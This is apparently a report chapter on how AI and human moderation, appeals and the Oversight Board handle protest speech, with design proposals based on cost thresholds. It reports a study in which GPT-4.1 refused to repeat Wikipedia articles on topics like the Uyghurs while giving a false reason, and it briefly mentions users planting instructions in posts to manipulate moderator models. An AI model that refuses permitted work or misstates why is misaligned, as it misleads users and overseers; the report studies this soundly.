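A system built to censor protest might perform very well by the censor's standard. If it removed 95 of every 100 peaceful calls to protest and no unrelated posts, its precision would be 100 per cent, yet every one of those removals would be wrongful under human rights law. Such a system would do more harm if it were better at interpreting context. When Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper in November 2022, a word list had nothing to match, but a model that could identify the gesture as protest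 could have removed the pictures.

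## Do large language models judge protest speech better?

A language model that can recognise a blank sheet of paper as protest may also be able to recognise "Death to the General" as a slogan rather than a threat. Whether this helps protesters depends largely on the model's instructions.

A language-model reviewer is a large language model that reads a post together with the written policy and decides whether the post breaks it. To review the student's clip, the company would give the model the rule on incitement, the caption, the video or a transcript of the chant, and perhaps a note that mass demonstrations against the General began on Monday. The model would return a verdict and, if asked, a reason. A classifier, by contrast, receives only the post, returns a score, and learns the rule only from posts that reviewers have labelled.

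A company can therefore change a rule much faster with a language model. When Meta began to allow "marg bar Khamenei" in January 2023, a classifier trained on years of removals would have needed new labels, but Meta could have given a language model the exception in one added sentence. A company could also give the model facts that a post doesn't contain, such as the protest anniversary in Cuba, and show it every image of the Argentine poem, when the human reviewer saw only one.

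A bad instruction takes effect as quickly as a good one. Meta's old guidance required removing "death to" statements about heads of state, so a model that followed it perfectly would have removed every post containing the Iranian slogan, including those a less careful reviewer might have missed. Users may also try to manipulate the model by putting instructions in their posts.

In practice, the two kinds of software differ less than this suggests. Meta also trains its language models on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a June 2026 Financial Times report. A model trained on the decisions of Facebook's Burmese reviewers could therefore repeat their mistake about swearing at China, even if the written rule allows such swearing.

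A language model's stated reasons could help users understand a removal, but they may not be its real cause. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes a test in which researchers asked chatbots to repeat Wikipedia articles. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused to repeat one on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, with the explanation that it was too long and complex. Yet the model repeated a longer article in more than 380 cases. Length was the stated reason for about 70 per cent of its refusals. A protester who received a false explanation like this could waste an appeal arguing against it.

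### How Meta came to rely on language models

Meta first cut back its automated removals. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company's filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations. For less severe violations, Meta would wait for a user to report the post. It would also require "much higher confidence" before its filters removed anything (quoted in Kayyali).

At the time, Meta was removing millions of posts a day. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, not counting action against large spam attacks. The company reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. It had turned off some error-prone systems, raised confidence thresholds and sometimes required more than one review before a removal. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter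 2025* (2025) reported a reduction of more than 75 per cent.

A company can make fewer wrongful removals without judging posts any better. Suppose it removes 1,000,000 posts and 150,000 of the removals are wrong. If it then removes half as many posts with the same precision, it makes only 75,000 mistakes but leaves up 425,000 violations it would previously have removed.

As evidence that this did not happen, Meta reported that violating content remained about as common as before under most of its rules. Violent and graphic content did increase on Facebook, from 0.06–0.07 per cent to about 0.09 per cent, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. The digital rights group SMEX (2025) objected that Meta had also changed how it assessed violations such as hate speech, so its figures probably did not reflect what was happening on its platforms. When a company relaxes a rule,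 posts that the rule used to forbid no longer count as violations.

Higher thresholds probably spared some lawful protest posts. But the reductions Meta reported cover only the United States, and neither those figures nor its later global ones separate out political speech. Waiting for reports protects people only if the company acts on them. In the Myanmar test, Facebook initially accepted three of 100 reports of hateful posts.

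Meta was testing language models in the same period, and in early 2025 it said they were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", which it did not name. It also used them to take posts out of the review queue when the models indicated with high confidence that no rule had been broken. This gives reviewers more time for difficult cases, but a mistake leaves a violation up without a reviewer seeing it. During the British riots, older software wrongly cleared a post urging people to set fire to buildings.

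Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use fewer outside contractors and introduce more advanced AI systems "over the next few years", each only after it had consistently outperformed the company's current methods. According to the Financial Times report, language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review by June, and Meta aimed to exceed 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of the year. It is unclear how many of these requests involved political speech, because the models could have reached half by taking over mostly spam and nudity.

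### Fewer errors on which posts?

The Decoder reports that, according to Meta, its language models have made 13 per cent fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10 per cent more violations in tests since March.

An average like this can hide worse performance on political speech, as the following invented figures show.

| | Errors by reviewers | Errors by models |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, nudity and spam | 80 | 55 |
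| Political speech | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 100 | 87 |

The models make 13 per cent fewer errors overall but 60 per cent more on political speech. No published evidence shows that Meta's models follow this pattern, but the overall figure does not rule it out.

Meta's March announcement gave results for scams, celebrity impersonation and sexual solicitation, but none for how the models judge political speech in a crisis. Meta reported that the new systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and cut user reports of impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80 per cent. They also found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. An earlier test, reported in December 2025, also concerned celebrity impersonation.

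Success at detecting scams is weak evidence that a model can judge protest slogans. One of the systems identified a fake sporting goods shop from its suspicious web address, unusually low prices and use of a real company's logo. Those clues mean much the same in any country, but "death to" can be a political slogan in Tehran and a threat when it names Salman Rushdie.

Meta also says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, up from about 80 languages before. That figure doesn't show how accurate the systems are in each language. A model may be able to process Sorani Kurdish but still misinterpret a Kurdish joke. Wider coverage could still be a large gain where Meta previously had no classifier, as with hostile speech in Hebrew in 2021.

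A model's error rate depends on what counts as an error. Before deploying a system, Meta compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Like the audits of Persian-speaking moderators, this comparison can show how well a model applies Meta's rules, but not whether its decisions respect human rights.

Some Meta staff are less confident in the models than the company is. One insider said the models still removed or shadow-banned harmless content and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that staff complained of too few performance measures, a criticism Meta rejects. The shift to AI moderation could save Meta billions of dollars a year, although the company denies that cost is the reason.

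Meta also recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. It is unclear which model produced the 13 per cent figure, and a result for one would not automatically apply to the other.

In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake. Such cases cannot show that language models make more errors than the systems they replace, because those systems also banned people wrongly. Also, not every automated error is evidence about language models. For example, Meta attributed the No Kings suspension to a security system.

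Meta may also find it harder to notice what its models miss. In March, it said it was starting to use AI to help measure how common violations are. If the same model, or a similar one, both moderates posts and measures violations, it may miss a coded threat twice, first leaving it up and then counting it as harmless. Having people who know the language check a sample would reduce this risk.

The Oversight Board's co-chairs asked Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They also worried that language models would decide what people can say "without human rights considerations necessarily at their core" (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced in October that the Board was studying the subject,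 with early and confidential access to Meta's system. How useful the Board's findings are to outsiders will depend partly on what the Board can publish. In the Colombian cartoon case, Meta barred it from publishing how many posts the company had removed.

### Similar scores, opposite errors

Researchers without access to Meta's system can still test how other language models moderate. *What Majority Labels Hide*, a November 2026 study, compared GPT-5.6 Terra, a general language model from OpenAI, with two smaller Arabic models, AraBERT and MARBERT. It used 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment was sexist. The researchers trained the smaller models on thousands of the labelled comments but gave Terra only a definition of sexism and some examples.

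On 1,347 test comments, Terra scored 0.80 and the better of the smaller models scored 0.77, where 1 is perfect. But their errors were very different, as these figures from *What Majority Labels Hide* show.

| | Smaller Arabic models | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged comments that no annotator found sexist | 12–14% | 18–23% |
| Flagged comments that all three found sexist | 78–80% | 93% |
| Wrongful flags as a share of all errors | 42–58% | 71–86% |

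Terra missed less sexism but flagged more harmless comments. The researchers examined 89 comments that Terra wrongly flagged and the smaller models judged correctly. Thirty-five of them gave religious advice about dress or modesty, and 22 were neutral debates about gender roles, money or law. In one comment, an Egyptian user told a woman that wearing the hijab was a religious duty, not a choice. None of the three Egyptian annotators considered this sexist. People arguing about a headscarf law might well write similar comments.

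Terra wrongly flagged even more comments when its instructions used a gender-neutral definition of sexism. Giving it the annotators' own definition reduced the problem but did not remove it. Adding examples usually helped both Terra and four language models built for Arabic. The Arabic models also tended to do better with English instructions than with Arabic ones. A model built for a language does not necessarily moderate it well. Without training on the labelled comments, the four Arabic models flagged between 27 and 52 per cent of the comments that no annotator found sexist.

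The study also casts doubt on using a model's own uncertainty to decide which comments to send to human reviewers. The annotators disagreed on a third of the comments, and Terra and the smaller models made far more errors on those. Terra's uncertainty was a poor guide to which comments had divided the annotators, scoring only 0.54 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Meta says that people will handle "the most nuanced, complex, and high-stakes decisions", so it will need a better way to identify them.

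These results do not show how a model would judge incitement in Palestinian Arabic. Sexism is a different subject, the study did not include that dialect, and the researchers selected more comments that were likely to be sexist. Terra was also not trained on the annotators' decisions, while Meta trains its models on its reviewers' decisions. That training may reduce wrongful flags, but it can also pass on the reviewers' mistakes.

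In the earlier test on random Bluesky posts, large models given the written policy caught far more violations than Bluesky's own system but also flagged many harmless posts. Together, the two experiments suggest that a general model without special training tends to flag too many posts. Neither used posts from a period of unrest, when new slogans could make the errors worse and giving the model a note about current events might reduce them.

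### Changes from one week to the next

A model's behaviour can change after a platform has tested it. The study that asked chatbots to repeat Wikipedia articles ran its tests every two weeks in the summer of 2025, using 3,121 articles in English and, for the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, also in Chinese translation. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent. OpenAI had not announced a change, and GPT-5 showed no such increase.

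Each topic had about ten articles at most, so the increase may be only about four refusals. Chance can also affect a single test. GPT-4.1 had not previously refused an article on anti-abortion movements, but when the researchers repeated the same request 100 times, it refused 75 times. A moderator this inconsistent could remove one protester's post and leave up an identical post by another, and testing the text once would not reveal the problem.

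*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* reports that the models also differed greatly in which topics they refused. DeepSeek refused about 31 per cent of the articles on topics that are politically sensitive in China, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 0.4 per cent for GPT-5. "Protests and Uprisings" was among the political topics refused most often by GPT-4.1 and by DeepSeek in Chinese. Across all topics, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of articles and its successor GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent. Replacing one model with another can therefore change the results considerably even if a company keeps the same written policy.

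The study is only indirect evidence of political bias in moderation, because DeepSeek might refuse to reproduce an article on censorship in China and still correctly decide that a user's post about it breaks no rule. Even so, the study gives Meta good reason to repeat its tests on political speech after switching from Gemini to Muse Spark.

### One model in place of many reviewers

Language models could help most when the number of posts suddenly rises. In the invented coup, reviewers could reach only a tenth of the posts in their queue, but language models with enough computing power could read all of them. Meta says its new systems can increase capacity in any language as needed. The extra capacity would be most valuable in languages such as Burmese, for which reviewers are hard to find, if the model understands the language well enough.

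A single model can repeat the same mistake across a whole platform. Suppose 50,000 people post a new slogan that the rules allow, and each human reviewer has a one in ten chance of misreading it. If one reviewer judges each post, the platform wrongly removes about 5,000. If two reviewers must agree to remove a post and their errors are independent, it removes about 500. A language model that misreads the slogan may remove nearly all 50,000, and running the same model again will prevent few of those errors.

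Four reviewers misjudged the Burmese tax post, which suggests that human reviewers are not fully independent either. A mistake that a language model repeats across posts is also easier to correct, since one change to its instructions could protect every later post and let the company search for posts it had wrongly removed. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and a protest may be over by then.

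A human reviewer may not be an independent check on a model, because the model's advice can influence the reviewer. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge real disputes between customers and merchants from the Chinese review platform Dianping. The researchers gave some participants advice and told them it came from AI, but had prepared it themselves from the judgements of real moderators.

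Without advice, participants showed several biases in favour of the merchants, the more powerful side. Advice weakened most of these biases, but it strengthened one and introduced another. Advice that explained why the other party did not deserve support could also lead people to side with the weaker party.

Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that the wording of a model's advice could affect whether a reviewer believes the police or the person who filmed them. However, the experiment did not test a language model or a political dispute, and a government has far more power over a protester than a merchant has over a customer. A platform could make the human check more independent by hiding the advice until the reviewer had made a first decision, but this would take longer.

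## Can a wrongly silenced protester get the post back in time?

When Meta wrongly removes a post, the user can ask the company to reconsider and then appeal to an outside body, but Meta may restore the post too late. The student's clip in the invented example announces a gathering for the next evening. If Meta restores it a week later, people can watch the footage, but the announcement is useless.

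### What happens to an appeal

The student starts the appeal from the removal notice. Some users in the cases Human Rights Watch collected could not appeal because the appeal button was missing, and someone whose post Meta has demoted may not receive a notice.

Once a protester appeals, software largely determines whether a person reviews the post or the case closes without human review. Sometimes Meta's software closes a case because time has run out, as the Oversight Board found with some reports about "From the river to the sea". In other cases, Meta rejects an appeal based on a classifier's score, as it did with the Al-Shifa video.

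A time limit on reviewing cases does the most harm during unrest. In the hypothetical coup, reviewers could reach only a tenth of their queue. If the platform closed the rest at a deadline, nine in ten cases would never be reviewed.

Closing appeals based on a classifier's score can repeat the original mistake. If the software has learned to treat a slogan as a threat, it will probably give the post a similarly high score the second time. Meta has not published the share of appeals it closes automatically.

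Meta has not promised that people will keep deciding appeals over individual posts. Having a language model read the student's explanation would be better than closing her appeal unread, but the review would be a poor check if the same model had removed the clip.

### What the Oversight Board can do

Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can take their case to the Oversight Board, according to its website (Oversight Board, 2024). The Board chooses which cases to hear. Its ruling on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law, and Meta has seven days to comply. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules or systems. Meta must respond to these publicly within 60 days but can refuse them.

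The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists three kinds of decision, all binding.

| Decision | When the Board uses it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Difficult or important cases | Full review with recommendations, usually meant to take 90 days |
| Expedited | Emergencies with urgent effects offline | A small panel decides within 30 days |
| Summary | Meta has already admitted its mistake | A panel explains the error, without public comments |

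The September 2026 ruling on the hospital and morgue videos from Iran was a summary decision, which sets no precedent, so the Board could decide the next such case differently.

The Oversight Board decides very few of the cases it receives. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), it received 558,235 in 2024, a third more than the year before, nearly all from users. It issued 65 decisions (32 standard, 31 summary and two expedited), or about one for every 8,600 cases. If Meta had been wrong in 5 per cent of the cases the Board received, about 28,000 complaints would have been justified.

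Until recently the Oversight Board dealt mainly with posts, although losing an account can silence an organiser far more completely than losing a post. In 2026 it completed what Meta called the Board's first review of the company's approach to disabling accounts. The case concerned a user Meta had permanently banned for severe threats against a journalist. The Board raised concerns about due process, which Bell (2026) also reported in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*.

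### Five posts and their dates

The table follows five posts or pairs of posts about protest, repression or war that Meta removed and later restored.

| Post | Posted | Removed | Restored | Board decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese post about withholding taxes | April 2021 | April 2021 | After the decision | August 2021 |
| Shared Al Jazeera report | May 2021 | May 2021 | Before the decision | September 2021 |
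| Cartoon of Khamenei | July 2022 | July 2022 | August 2022 | January 2023 |
| Al-Shifa Hospital video | November 2023 | November 2023 | Before the decision | December 2023 |
| Iranian hospital and morgue videos | February 2026 | Date not published | Before the decision | September 2026 |

The Al Jazeera report was about an ultimatum that expired at 6 p.m. on the day of the post, so no appeal could realistically have restored it while it was still news. The cartoon was published for a day of protest and came back after that day had passed. The tax post returned after about four months. The army was still in power and the argument for withholding taxes still applied, but the author had lost those months of readers.

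Al-Shifa is the most encouraging case. The Oversight Board used its expedited procedure and ruled within about six weeks of the post, while the war continued and people were still arguing about what had happened at the hospital. Even so, six weeks is a long time for breaking news. The Board gives no exact dates of removal or restoration for the Iranian videos, so it is impossible to say how long families looking for their dead went without the morgue footage.

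In four of the five rows, Meta restored the material before the Board ruled, once the Board had drawn attention to it. Much of the delay therefore came before anyone with enough knowledge had looked at the post. The Oversight Board's *Q1 2023 transparency report* points the same way. The Board shortlisted 27 cases that quarter, and Meta decided on a second look that it had been wrong in 17 of them. It restored eight posts and took down nine. (The Board seeks out difficult cases, so 63 per cent is not Meta's general error rate.)

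A formal ruling takes much longer. The Board announced the Khamenei case on 4 October 2022 and decided it 97 days later. Its four decisions that quarter took 140 days on average, against its target of 90. A faster Board would shorten only part of the wait, because the people who wrote these posts had already waited for Meta's own appeals and for the Board to choose their case.

The posts in these five cases were restored, but a protester whose case the Board does not choose may never get the post back. No public record shows how many of those protesters had posts wrongly removed.

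### Is the Board worth having?

The best argument for the Board is that changing one rule can protect far more posts than the Board could review. On its advice, Meta introduced a short exercise that clears a user's first strike. In three months of early 2025, nearly 3 million users started the exercise and more than 80 per cent finished it. It is not available for the most severe violations, which include glorifying dangerous organisations. Meta has applied the rule against this to many posts about Gaza.

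The Board's advice on *shaheed* may also have had a wide effect. After Meta changed its policy, the daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5 per cent. The Board compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, a period of intense fighting and then a ceasefire in Gaza, so news events could explain some of the increase.

The Oversight Board also publishes its reasons. Its *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* says that users previously did not know which rules they had supposedly broken, and that no other body like the Board exists. Much of the public evidence on protest cases comes from the Board's questions to Meta.

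Critics can reply that the Board's influence depends on Meta, which may ignore its advice. By August 2025 the Board had made 317 recommendations. It says that 74 per cent of them were implemented, in progress or described by Meta as work it already did. That is a generous measure of success, since published information confirmed full implementation of only 60, or 19 per cent, and partial implementation of another 47. Meta had declined 46, and some of the rest may be further along than outsiders can verify.

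Meta's updates can also overstate what it has finished. After the case on Donald Trump's suspension, the Board asked for figures on restricted accounts worldwide, broken down by region and country. In its March 2026 update, Meta marked this "Complete" and pointed to reports that cover only the European Union. The Board had also asked Meta to survey researchers on whether the Meta Content Library, a tool for studying public posts, was an adequate replacement for CrowdTangle. It wanted at least 75 per cent to say they could reasonably continue their work. Meta closed this recommendation, citing improvements to the tool, but gave no survey result.

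Meta also funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already given if it dislikes a ruling, but it can decline to give more. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) relays the Board's announcement in May that Meta had secured its work for another year, without disclosing the amount. Techyes' *Meta gives oversight board 13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* reports that the news site Platformer put the amount at $13 million and that the payment followed a cut earlier in the year. It leaves open whether Meta will fund the Board after 2028. None of this shows that money has influenced a decision, and the Board has overturned Meta in most of the cases described here. But the Board is in a weak position to insist on an answer from Meta while it has to ask the company for its next budget.

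### Who gets extra review?

Under a programme called cross-check, Meta keeps a list of accounts whose posts get extra review. If software or a reviewer finds that a listed account's post breaks a rule, other people examine the post before Meta acts. The Oversight Board's co-chairs describe the programme as a way to protect "important civic entities", and Meta decides who qualifies. Listed accounts have included Al Jazeera's page and the news platform that posted the Cuban video. Meta also uses software to select some other users' posts for a second review, but those users aren't guaranteed one.

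In a 2022 advisory opinion, the Board found that the list also covered business partners, and that the programme seemed designed more for Meta's commercial interests than for its human rights commitments. The Board wanted Meta to prioritise speech that matters for human rights and to publish the criteria for inclusion. Four years later, the Board's co-chairs still could not tell why No Kings had been left off the list.

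The Al Jazeera and hostage cases showed how users without a listed account lose out. The list also favours people who were prominent before the unrest. For example, a list drawn up in early 2026 could not have included India's Cockroach Janata Party.

Simply adding more accounts to the extra review would also keep posts that really do incite violence online until the review ends. The backlog that kept the Cuban video online for seven months would have been dangerous if the post had been a militia leader's call to attack a village.

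Protesters without a listed account may be able to reach Meta through its Trusted Partners, a network of civil society groups and researchers in 113 countries who can report urgent problems directly. In the second quarter of 2024, Meta resolved 81 per cent of their cases within five days, up from 69 per cent two years earlier, while handling four times as much content. This channel is much faster than the Board, but five days is still too long to wait when the gathering is tomorrow evening, and the channel helps only those who know a partner.

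### Rights in the European Union

Suppose the student now lives in Berlin and posts her clip there. If Meta removes or demotes the clip or suspends her account, Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act legally requires it to give her a statement of reasons. Meta must identify the rule or law it applied, give the relevant facts and disclose whether software was involved in the decision.

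Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain to Meta, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and Meta may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. This rules out the kind of automatic closure used in the Khamenei cartoon case. Meta's median time to decide a complaint is 0.9 hours, so it could plausibly restore her clip before the gathering. The median does not show whether the decisions were right, and the law doesn't specify how closely a person must review each complaint.

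If Meta refuses, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, which normally has up to 90 days to decide. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) describes how one such body works. The user submits a form at no charge, and the centre asks the platform for the disputed post. Its staff judge whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. A user may therefore still lose if her post broke a bad rule. If the platform doesn't send the post within 30 days, the centre can make a "default decision" in the user's favour without reviewing the content.

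The centre made more than 10,200 decisions that year, which took 65 days on average. Default decisions made up 72 per cent. The centre did see the post in nearly 600 removal cases, and it disagreed with the platform in 52 per cent of them. It disagreed in 22 of 36 removals under rules on dangerous organisations and in 12 of 20 under rules on violence and crime. These rules are the most likely to affect protesters, but the numbers are small and the centre does not say how many of the posts were political.

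The centre's decisions are not binding, so platforms may ignore them. Civil society groups won about two-thirds of more than 1,000 disputes over alleged hate speech that platforms had left up, but the centre knew of only "a handful" of cases where a platform then acted. The centre also received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100. An organiser whose account is suspended would therefore probably get a default decision and remain suspended.

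The newest figures show much more demand and the same obstacles. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), published in November, counts 43,000 disputes in the year to September. The centre overturned 74 per cent of the decisions it could review, but that figure includes scams and hate speech that platforms left up, so it is not the error rate for removals. The centre asked Google for more than 850 items and received two. It had cut its average time by two weeks, but even seven weeks would be too long for most protests.

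These rights also apply only to people in the European Union. An Iranian exile in Berlin can use them, but her cousin in Tehran can only appeal to Meta and then to the Oversight Board, which is very unlikely to take her case.

### The mistakes that appeals don't reveal

Companies sometimes publish how many appeals succeed. Automattic's *Report Appeals* shows that users of Tumblr, the blogging platform Automattic owns, won 43 per cent of their appeals in the first half of 2025 and lost 39 per cent. The rest were duplicates. Excluding those, users won 52 per cent. These appeals cover every subject, and some concern the handling of users' reports, so these figures are not error rates for political posts.

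A success rate also describes only the people who appealed. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 1,000 of the removals are wrong. A hundred of the wronged users appeal, and 80 of them win. Another 180 people appeal against correct removals and lose. The success rate is 29 per cent, but the true error rate is 10 per cent. The platform has found only 80 of its 1,000 mistakes, and it would report an error rate of 0.8 per cent if it counted restored posts as a share of removals.

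Protesters have particular reasons not to appeal. Someone in Tehran may not want to draw more attention to an account that criticises the government. Others may decide that the post will be worthless by the time anyone answers the appeal.

Differences in appeal rates can also make the language a platform moderates worst look like one of its best. Suppose the platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages, out of the same total number of removals, and restores every one that is appealed. If users appeal 20 per cent of these wrongful removals in one language and 5 per cent in the other, the platform will restore 200 posts in the first and 50 in the second. Judged by restored posts, the software would seem to make a quarter as many mistakes in the second language, even though it made the same number in both.

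## What would a moderator built around human rights have to do?

Appeals correct few wrongful removals, and often do so too late, so protesters depend mainly on a platform's first decision. No system will always get that decision right. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that platforms must therefore choose which mistakes they would rather make, and should be open about the choice.

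### The cost rule

Suppose software estimates that a post has a probability p of breaking a rule. If the platform leaves the post up, the expected cost is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the harm from a missed violation. If it removes the post, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong, where C_wrong is the harm from a wrongful removal. Removal is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_miss,

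which rearranges to

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule for any decision with two possible errors. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so a company doesn't have to put an absolute value on silencing a protester. A company that sets the threshold at 80 per cent treats a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a missed violation, because 4 / (4 + 1) is 0.8. At 25 per cent, it treats a wrongful removal as one third as bad. Any threshold implies such a comparison, even if nobody at the company writes it down.

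The rule helps interpret the thresholds that the Wall Street Journal reported for hiding comments in October 2023. To justify a fall from 80 to 25 per cent, the harm from missing a violation would have had to grow twelvefold relative to the harm from hiding a harmless comment. The gap between 40 per cent for the wider region and 25 per cent for the Palestinian territories implies that hiding a harmless comment from Ramallah was treated as half as harmful, relative to missing a violation, as hiding one from Beirut. Both inferences assume that Meta's scores were well calibrated.

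In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 public comments. When the model gave a comment a toxicity score of 0.97, on average only 49 per cent of human raters had called it toxic. A platform that removed everything the model scored above 0.8 would remove many comments that most raters did not consider toxic.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found that all six general-purpose language models tested were overconfident, and that recalibrating each model with one numerical correction reduced its calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. But the correction did not change how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. These were small, older models and the tests did not concern protests, so the size of the improvement may not carry over.

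### Why a crisis raises both costs

During unrest, failing to remove a post that urges people to burn down a shop can lead to a fire the same night. Wrongful removals also do more harm than usual, because a removed video may be the only record of a killing, and the announcement of a march is out of date within hours. If both harms double, their ratio stays the same, and so should the confidence threshold for removing a post. A platform should lower that threshold only if the harm from missed violations has risen by more than the harm from wrongful removals. It might have good evidence of that for calls to bring weapons to a march, but none for graphic footage.

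Violations may also become more common. The usual correction for a changed base rate accounts for this by raising each post's score, so the threshold should stay the same. If one post in a hundred breaks the rule and a particular post has a 70 per cent chance of doing so, the same post has an 88 per cent chance once three in a hundred break it, which puts it above an unchanged threshold of 80 per cent. Lowering the threshold as well because violations are more common would count the same change twice.

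One of the simulated moderators in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) automatically lowers its removal threshold whenever harmful content rises above a target. Its formula depends only on the amount of harmful content, so it would do this no matter how much lawful speech the lower threshold removed.

### When software should leave the decision to a person

Suppose that one human review has a weight of 1, a missed violation 5 and a wrongful removal 20, and that the reviewer always judges correctly. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rules. Removing the post without review makes sense only if 20 × (1 − p) is less than 1, so p must exceed 95 per cent. Leaving it up without review makes sense only if 5p is less than 1, so p must be below 20 per cent. A person reviews posts that fall between these thresholds.

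If a crisis doubles both kinds of harm, the range for human review widens to between 10 and 97.5 per cent, just when reviewers have the most to read. Each review then becomes a greater burden because it delays another. If that burden rises to 4 units, the range shrinks to between 40 and 90 per cent, and software makes more decisions alone. Standby reviewers who know the language limit that burden, which reduces both kinds of error.

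*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a case where a wrong automatic action is weighted as heavily as ten human reviews, so software should act alone only above 90 per cent confidence. In a test on Portuguese text, the combined burden of errors and reviews at this threshold was equivalent to about a quarter of a review per item with a well-calibrated model. With the raw scores of a poorly calibrated multilingual model, it was 0.99 of a review per item, hardly better than having a person check everything. Very high thresholds are also hard to verify. When an error was weighted as heavily as 100 reviews, one comparison between corrected and uncorrected scores depended on five errors against one in 1,000 items. Few platforms will have enough labelled posts in Sorani Kurdish to make a more reliable comparison.

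### From legal requirements to design

The cost rule covers only part of what human rights law requires. The other parts also have counterparts in a system's design.

| Legal requirement | What the system needs |
|---|---|
| Clear public rules | Published rules, reviewer guidance and default assumptions, with dated notices of crisis changes |
| Legitimate aim | A stated aim for each rule, such as protecting people from violence |
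| Necessity | Milder actions to consider before removal |
| Proportionality | Costs that vary with the severity of the harm and of the penalty |
| Rabat factors | Information about events, the speaker, the target and the audience |
| Non-discrimination | Limits on differences in error rates between languages and dialects |
| Remedy | Human review, fast restoration, cancelled strikes and correction of copies |

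Meta's confidential list of high-risk people, which made "marg bar Khamenei" a violation, would fail the first requirement. So would its unpublished default for interpreting the Burmese word that can mean either China or Chinese people. A company may reasonably keep some details secret, such as the posting speed that triggers a spam filter, because spammers who knew the limit would stay just below it, but it has much less reason to hide what a word in its rules means.

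To meet the test of necessity, a platform needs a range of actions of increasing severity: a warning screen, a limit on sharing, removal without a strike and removal with one. It can choose between them using the same arithmetic. As before, a missed violation counts as a harm of 5 and a wrongful removal as a harm of 20. If limiting a post's spread reduces the harm of a violation to 2 but does a harm of 3 to a lawful speaker, a platform with no reviewer available should leave the post up when p is below 50 per cent, limit its spread between 50 and 89 per cent, and remove it above that. Without the option of limiting spread, it would remove everything above 80 per cent.

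The middle option saves some lawful posts from removal, but it also restricts posts scored between 50 and 80 per cent that the platform would otherwise have left alone. Douek argues that reducing a post's reach does not directly limit anyone's ability to speak. But for a protester trying to fill a square by evening, losing most of her audience can be nearly as bad as removal. The Oversight Board held in the hostage case that a warning screen and exclusion from recommendations have different functions, and that Meta should sometimes use one without the other. A warning screen suits footage of a corpse, but it does not make a call to burn down a mosque less dangerous. A milder action is fair only if the user learns of it and can appeal.

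Proportionality requires different thresholds for different rules. For a crude insult to a minister, a wrongful removal might count as nine times as bad as a miss, which gives a threshold of 90 per cent. For a call to attack a mosque tonight, a miss might count as four times as bad as a wrongful removal, which gives a threshold of 20 per cent. But four out of five posts just above that second threshold would break no rule. Removing them is hard to reconcile with the requirement of a direct and immediate connection between the words and a threat. A rights-based design could therefore also forbid the removal of any political post that is more likely than not to be lawful. For those posts, it could use only brief, reversible measures, such as stopping reshares for an hour while a person reviews the post.

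To apply the Rabat factors, the system needs the whole post, including every image and a transcript of the audio, and a dated note on current events. It also needs to know whether the speaker commands armed men, whether the target is in danger, and how fast the post is spreading. A post with three viewers may need a second review when it reaches 500,000. Collecting this information creates a risk, because a file on who leads the opposition would be valuable to the government. The platform should use such facts for the decision and then delete them. The note on current events can also cause harm, since calling a march a riot would bias every decision that day. Publishing the note would let local journalists and rights groups point out errors.

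### Who writes the labels?

The system's probabilities and its tests both depend on people's judgements about example posts. *What Majority Labels Hide* shows how much the choice of people matters. In its first pilot, the researchers recruited annotators by country of residence, and some gave markedly different answers from the rest. The researchers then also required the right nationality and country of birth, and chose three people for each dialect, including at least one woman.

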